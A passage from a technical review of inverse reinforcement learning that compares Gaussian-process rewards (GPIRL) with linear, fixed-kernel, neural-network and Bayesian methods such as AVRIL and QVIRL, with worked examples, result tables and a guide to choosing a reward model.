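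Ober and colleagues report that training on small random batches of data reduces the overfitting, and that averaging over the network's weights can remove it. Averaging would take a lot of computation here, because each sampled set of weights requires its own soft policy. Small batches also reduce computation less than usual, because even a single demonstration depends on the rewards of many states.

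Wilson and colleagues suggest options that need less computation, such as training the network beforehand and then freezing it, penalising large weights, or maximising the probability of part of the data given the rest. All three could also be used with demonstrations. For example, a modeller could fit the inducing rewards to half of the paths and choose the feature layer by how well it predicts the other half. In binary world, this would favour the count over a feature that memorised the visited patterns, provided the two halves covered different parts of the grid.

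## Choosing between a Gaussian process and other reward models

A Gaussian process needs more data than a weighted sum of features, and it cannot handle problems as large as those a neural network can. It is most useful when someone has measured roughly the right features but doesn't know which ones matter or how they combine.

### Linear rewards

A linear reward model is the better choice when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Levine and colleagues expected linear methods to match GPIRL in that case, and the linear version of Levine and Koltun's method needed fewer examples than the Gaussian-process version.

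Such features are hard to find. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start with polynomials of the state variables, such as speed, speed squared and speed times distance. A maximum-entropy method makes the learned policy's average features match the demonstrator's. If the features include speed and its square, the policy matches the mean and variance of the demonstrator's speed. They choose among the candidates using the correlation between the features and trajectory probabilities. The resulting rewards captured expert behaviour on several nonlinear control tasks.

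A linear reward could represent the earlier example of a driver who slows down only near the police if its features included products of variables. But 20 variables have 230 polynomial terms of degree one or two, and a low-degree polynomial cannot form a sharp step at two car-lengths. A linear reward is still worth fitting first. If GPIRL does no better in held-out environments, the linear reward is the better choice because it is easier to explain and has no kernel to tune.

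### What a Gaussian process adds to a fixed kernel

Suppose the modeller chooses all the kernel settings in advance. The kernel then defines a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains weighted sums of kernel functions centred on particular points, along with the limits of such sums:

$$r(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \lVert r \rVert^2 = \alpha^\top K \alpha$$

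The norm $\lVert r \rVert$ is large for functions that take large values or change quickly between similar states. GPIRL's posterior mean has this form, with $\alpha = K^{-1}u$. Its squared norm is therefore $u^\top K^{-1} K K^{-1} u = u^\top K^{-1} u$, which is the quantity that GPIRL's prior penalises. The determinant and the hyperparameter prior are constants when the kernel is fixed, so the most probable reward maximises

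$$\log P(D \mid r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$$

Someone could choose this penalty simply to keep the reward smooth, without using a Gaussian process, and would get the same answer. In the example of the driver who picks the first of two destinations nine times out of ten, both approaches give a reward gap of 1.54. Raising the overall variance $\beta$ from 1 to 4 weakens the penalty and increases the gap to 1.95, closer to the unpenalised 2.20.

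With a limited set of inducing points, the search for a reward function considers only sums of kernel functions centred on those points. Each sum is a linear reward whose features are a state's similarities to the inducing points. A fixed kernel therefore replaces hand-designed features with similarity to example states.

A Gaussian process also provides a way to learn the kernel settings and a variance for each prediction. Learning the settings matters most when each feature has its own weight. Trying every combination of five values for 20 weights would take about 95 trillion fits, whereas GPIRL adjusts all the weights at once by following a gradient. The variance is useful, but GPIRL's formula leaves out the uncertainty about the fitted rewards. If a single length scale suits all the features, a modeller can choose it on held-out demonstrations and lose little. Fixing the kernel during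 each fit also prevents the collapse that GPIRL's extra penalties guard against.

### Kernel rewards in mean-field games

Two recent papers apply fixed-kernel rewards to mean-field games, which model very large populations. Each agent responds to how the population is distributed over the states, not to any other individual. For example, a driver chooses a route based on how congested the roads are. In a stationary equilibrium, each driver's policy is optimal given the congestion, and the congestion stays the same when everyone follows that policy.

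In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) learn a reward that depends on the state, the action and the population's distribution. They look for the most random policy that reproduces this distribution and the demonstrators' average kernel features. The solution is a soft policy with the same equations as GPIRL's. They prove that gradient ascent with small enough steps brings the gradient to zero, and that any point with a zero gradient solves the problem. GPIRL has no such guarantee because it changes the kernel during fitting. However, the proof assumes that the population's distribution and the average features are known exactly, and they leave the effect of limited data to future work.

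The experiment has two routes and four levels of congestion. The demonstrators prefer the main road in light traffic and the alternative in heavy traffic. The table gives the probability that they choose the main road.

| Congestion | Demonstrators | Linear reward | Kernel reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Light to medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Medium to heavy | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
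| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The overall policy error was 0.10% with the kernel reward and 11.60% with the linear reward. But the linear reward had no features for combinations of congestion and route, and Anahtarci and colleagues acknowledge that adding them would have allowed a perfect fit. The kernel reward also had 12 parameters to match only four independent probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that combinations of features matter, but gives little evidence of how well a kernel predicts behaviour in new situations. The experiment also used a step size more than ten times the largest that the convergence proof covers, although the method still converged.

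*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents who maximise their long-run average reward. Without a discount factor, repeatedly applying the soft-policy equations may not converge to one answer. The paper solves this by subtracting from the transition probabilities a part that is the same for every state and action. In its example, there are four states and every transition has a probability of at least 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from each probability leaves a total of 0.8, which acts as a discount factor. The subtraction doesn't change the policy because it shifts every $Q$ value by the same constant.

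In the example, consumers choose between two service providers, and their reward depends nonlinearly on each provider's popularity. The learned action probabilities were within 0.065 of the true ones. Some error was unavoidable because the consumers always took the best action, and a soft policy can only approach that behavior as its rewards grow without limit. Neither paper's objective includes the norm penalty that would stop this growth. In the destination example, if a driver picks the first destination all ten times, the learned reward gap would be infinite without the penalty and 2.13 with it.

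Both papers use a Gaussian kernel with a fixed width instead of learning the kernel. The width is 0.5 in the first paper and 0.9 in the second, which is equivalent to giving every input a feature weight of 4 and about 1.2, respectively. The methods have convergence guarantees, but they don't show which features matter or measure uncertainty.

### Neural networks and large problems

In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues compared GPIRL with a neural network that had two hidden layers and used the same kind of soft policy. On objectworld with two colours, GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network caught up when given more. The network overfitted slightly more when the world contained distracting colours, but it did much better on binary world. Wulfmeier and colleagues also argued that networks scale better. GPIRL compares each state with every inducing point, and a complicated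 reward needs many of them. Going from 100 to 5,000 inducing points makes inverting the kernel matrix 125,000 times as slow. A network takes the same time per state however many demonstrations it learned from. But this argument covers only the reward model, because both methods had to solve for the soft policy again after each update. The experiments are also more than a decade old, so they are weak evidence about how much data a network needs today.

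Large applications have since tended to use methods that learn a single best reward. Bajgar and colleagues list examples from robotics, self-driving cars in heavy traffic and route-finding in Google Maps, and note that this work generally does not produce a distribution over rewards. A single reward may be enough to copy behaviour in familiar conditions, where a large company can also test the resulting policy directly. But it does not show whether other rewards would explain the same demonstrations equally well.

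Work from 2025 and 2026 extends reward learning to problems far beyond what GPIRL can handle, partly by avoiding repeated planning. GenPQR, for example, needs no planning during fitting. Kim and colleagues use a flexible reward model with their limits on how suboptimal each demonstrator can be, and have tested the method on fine-tuning large language models. A constant reward also satisfies these limits, so they need another rule to select a useful reward.

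### Bayesian methods that avoid repeated planning

The original Bayesian approach to inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, samples many possible rewards and solves the decision problem for each one. This quickly becomes impractical if solving the problem once means training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by training two networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for each reward, and the other gives $Q$ values, which determine the action probabilities. Their method, AVRIL, maximises

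$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')} \Big[ \log P_Q(a \mid s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a)) \,\|\, p(R(s,a))\big) + c \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big) \Big]$$

The sum runs over recorded steps, each with the next state $s'$ and next action $a'$. $P_Q$ is the probability of the action under the $Q$ values, $q$ is the learned distribution over rewards and $p$ is the prior. The last term, weighted by $c$, makes the two networks agree. For example, if $Q$ is 2 now and 1.5 at the next step, a discount factor of 0.9 implies a reward of $2 - 0.9 \times 1.5 = 0.65$, to which the first network should assign a high probability. The method needs neither transition probabilities nor a simulator.

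That makes it suitable for medical records, since nobody can experiment on patients to see what a policy does. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on daily intensive care records, predicting whether clinicians would use a ventilator and, in a harder version, antibiotics as well. The table shows the share of held-out decisions each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Ventilator | Ventilator and antibiotics |
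|---|---|---|
| Copying the clinicians' actions directly | 0.873 | 0.700 |
| Energy-based distribution matching, the most accurate rival | 0.882 | 0.716 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.754 |
| A new policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.718 |

AVRIL's own policy was the most accurate, but a new policy trained on its reward was only slightly better than direct copying. High accuracy doesn't show that the method found the clinicians' real priorities. Another version used a weighted sum of patient measurements as the reward and kept a neural network as the policy. A modeller can therefore interpret the reward's weights without restricting the policy to a simple form. In that version, blood pressure had the largest effect.

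AVRIL's variances are less useful. In a 10-by-10 grid, they were low along the demonstrated routes and high elsewhere, so they showed where data were missing. But they do not reflect the amount of data. All three terms of the objective are inside the sum over demonstrations, so duplicating every demonstration doubles the objective and leaves the best solution unchanged. Chan and van der Schaar describe their prior as a Gaussian process, but the objective treats each reward separately, with no covariances between states. Any similarity between the rewards of similar states has to come from the network.

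QVIRL, a 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues, replaces AVRIL's single estimate of the $Q$ values with a distribution. To derive rewards from this distribution, QVIRL must compute the value of the best next action, which is the maximum of several Gaussian variables and is not itself Gaussian. It uses a 1961 approximation that takes the variables two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the replacement has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. The resulting reward distribution is Gaussian, so QVIRL can compare it directly with the prior.

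QVIRL's uncertainty also needs checking, because its objective uses the average probability of each action, whereas a standard variational method would average the log probability. If the driver in the two-destination example keeps choosing the first destination 90% of the time, the standard deviation of the reward gap levels off at about 0.9, when it should fall towards zero as the driver makes more trips. Comparing QVIRL's results with those of a slower sampling method on a small version of the problem, as Bajgar and colleagues do with gridworlds, would show whether this matters in practice.

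### Matching the reward model to the problem

The number of states is often the first limit on GPIRL. With a million states, the earlier grid calculation requires about 100 billion updates of $Q$ values, which is feasible on a modern computer if each action leads to only a few possible next states. GPIRL can't handle camera images as states unless someone first reduces them to a few measurements.

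The number of relevant features is the next limit, because the inducing points must cover all their combinations. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) lists poor data efficiency in high dimensions among the main weaknesses of Gaussian-process regression, along with the difficulty of choosing a kernel and the heavy computation that large data sets require. The objectworld tests showed that irrelevant features do less harm in GPIRL.

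Applications of Gaussian-process rewards from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find. The best documented is Park and Collins's 2026 system for tuning exoskeletons, which learns from comparisons and has not yet been tested in human trials. For learning from demonstrations, the closest recent example is QVIRL, although its Gaussian process models $Q$ values instead of rewards. GPIRL is a reasonable choice for a small, well-understood problem, but there is little recent evidence of how it performs in practice.

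The table gives a starting point for each kind of problem. If several rows apply, the transfer test is the best way to choose between them.

| Problem | Model to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The features probably add up to the reward, or demonstrations are very scarce | Linear reward with a soft policy | Misses combinations of features |
| Tens of demonstrations, a manageable list of states, and good features of unknown importance | GPIRL | Feature weights need careful reading, and the variance is incomplete |
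| One length scale suits all the features | Fixed kernel with a norm penalty | Does not show which features matter |
| The reward depends on a simple combination of many features | DGP-IRL or a small neural network | Harder to interpret and easier to overfit |
| Continuous control with smooth features | Levine and Koltun's local method | Ignores routes far from the demonstrations |
| Images or a huge number of states, with plenty of data | Neural network with a single best reward | No measure of uncertainty |
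| Recorded data only, with no simulator | Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL | Variances do not reflect the amount of data |
| A large problem where uncertainty matters | Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL | Uncertainty needs checking, and there are no direct feature weights |
| Demonstrators with different goals | *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* | Repeated planning makes it slow |
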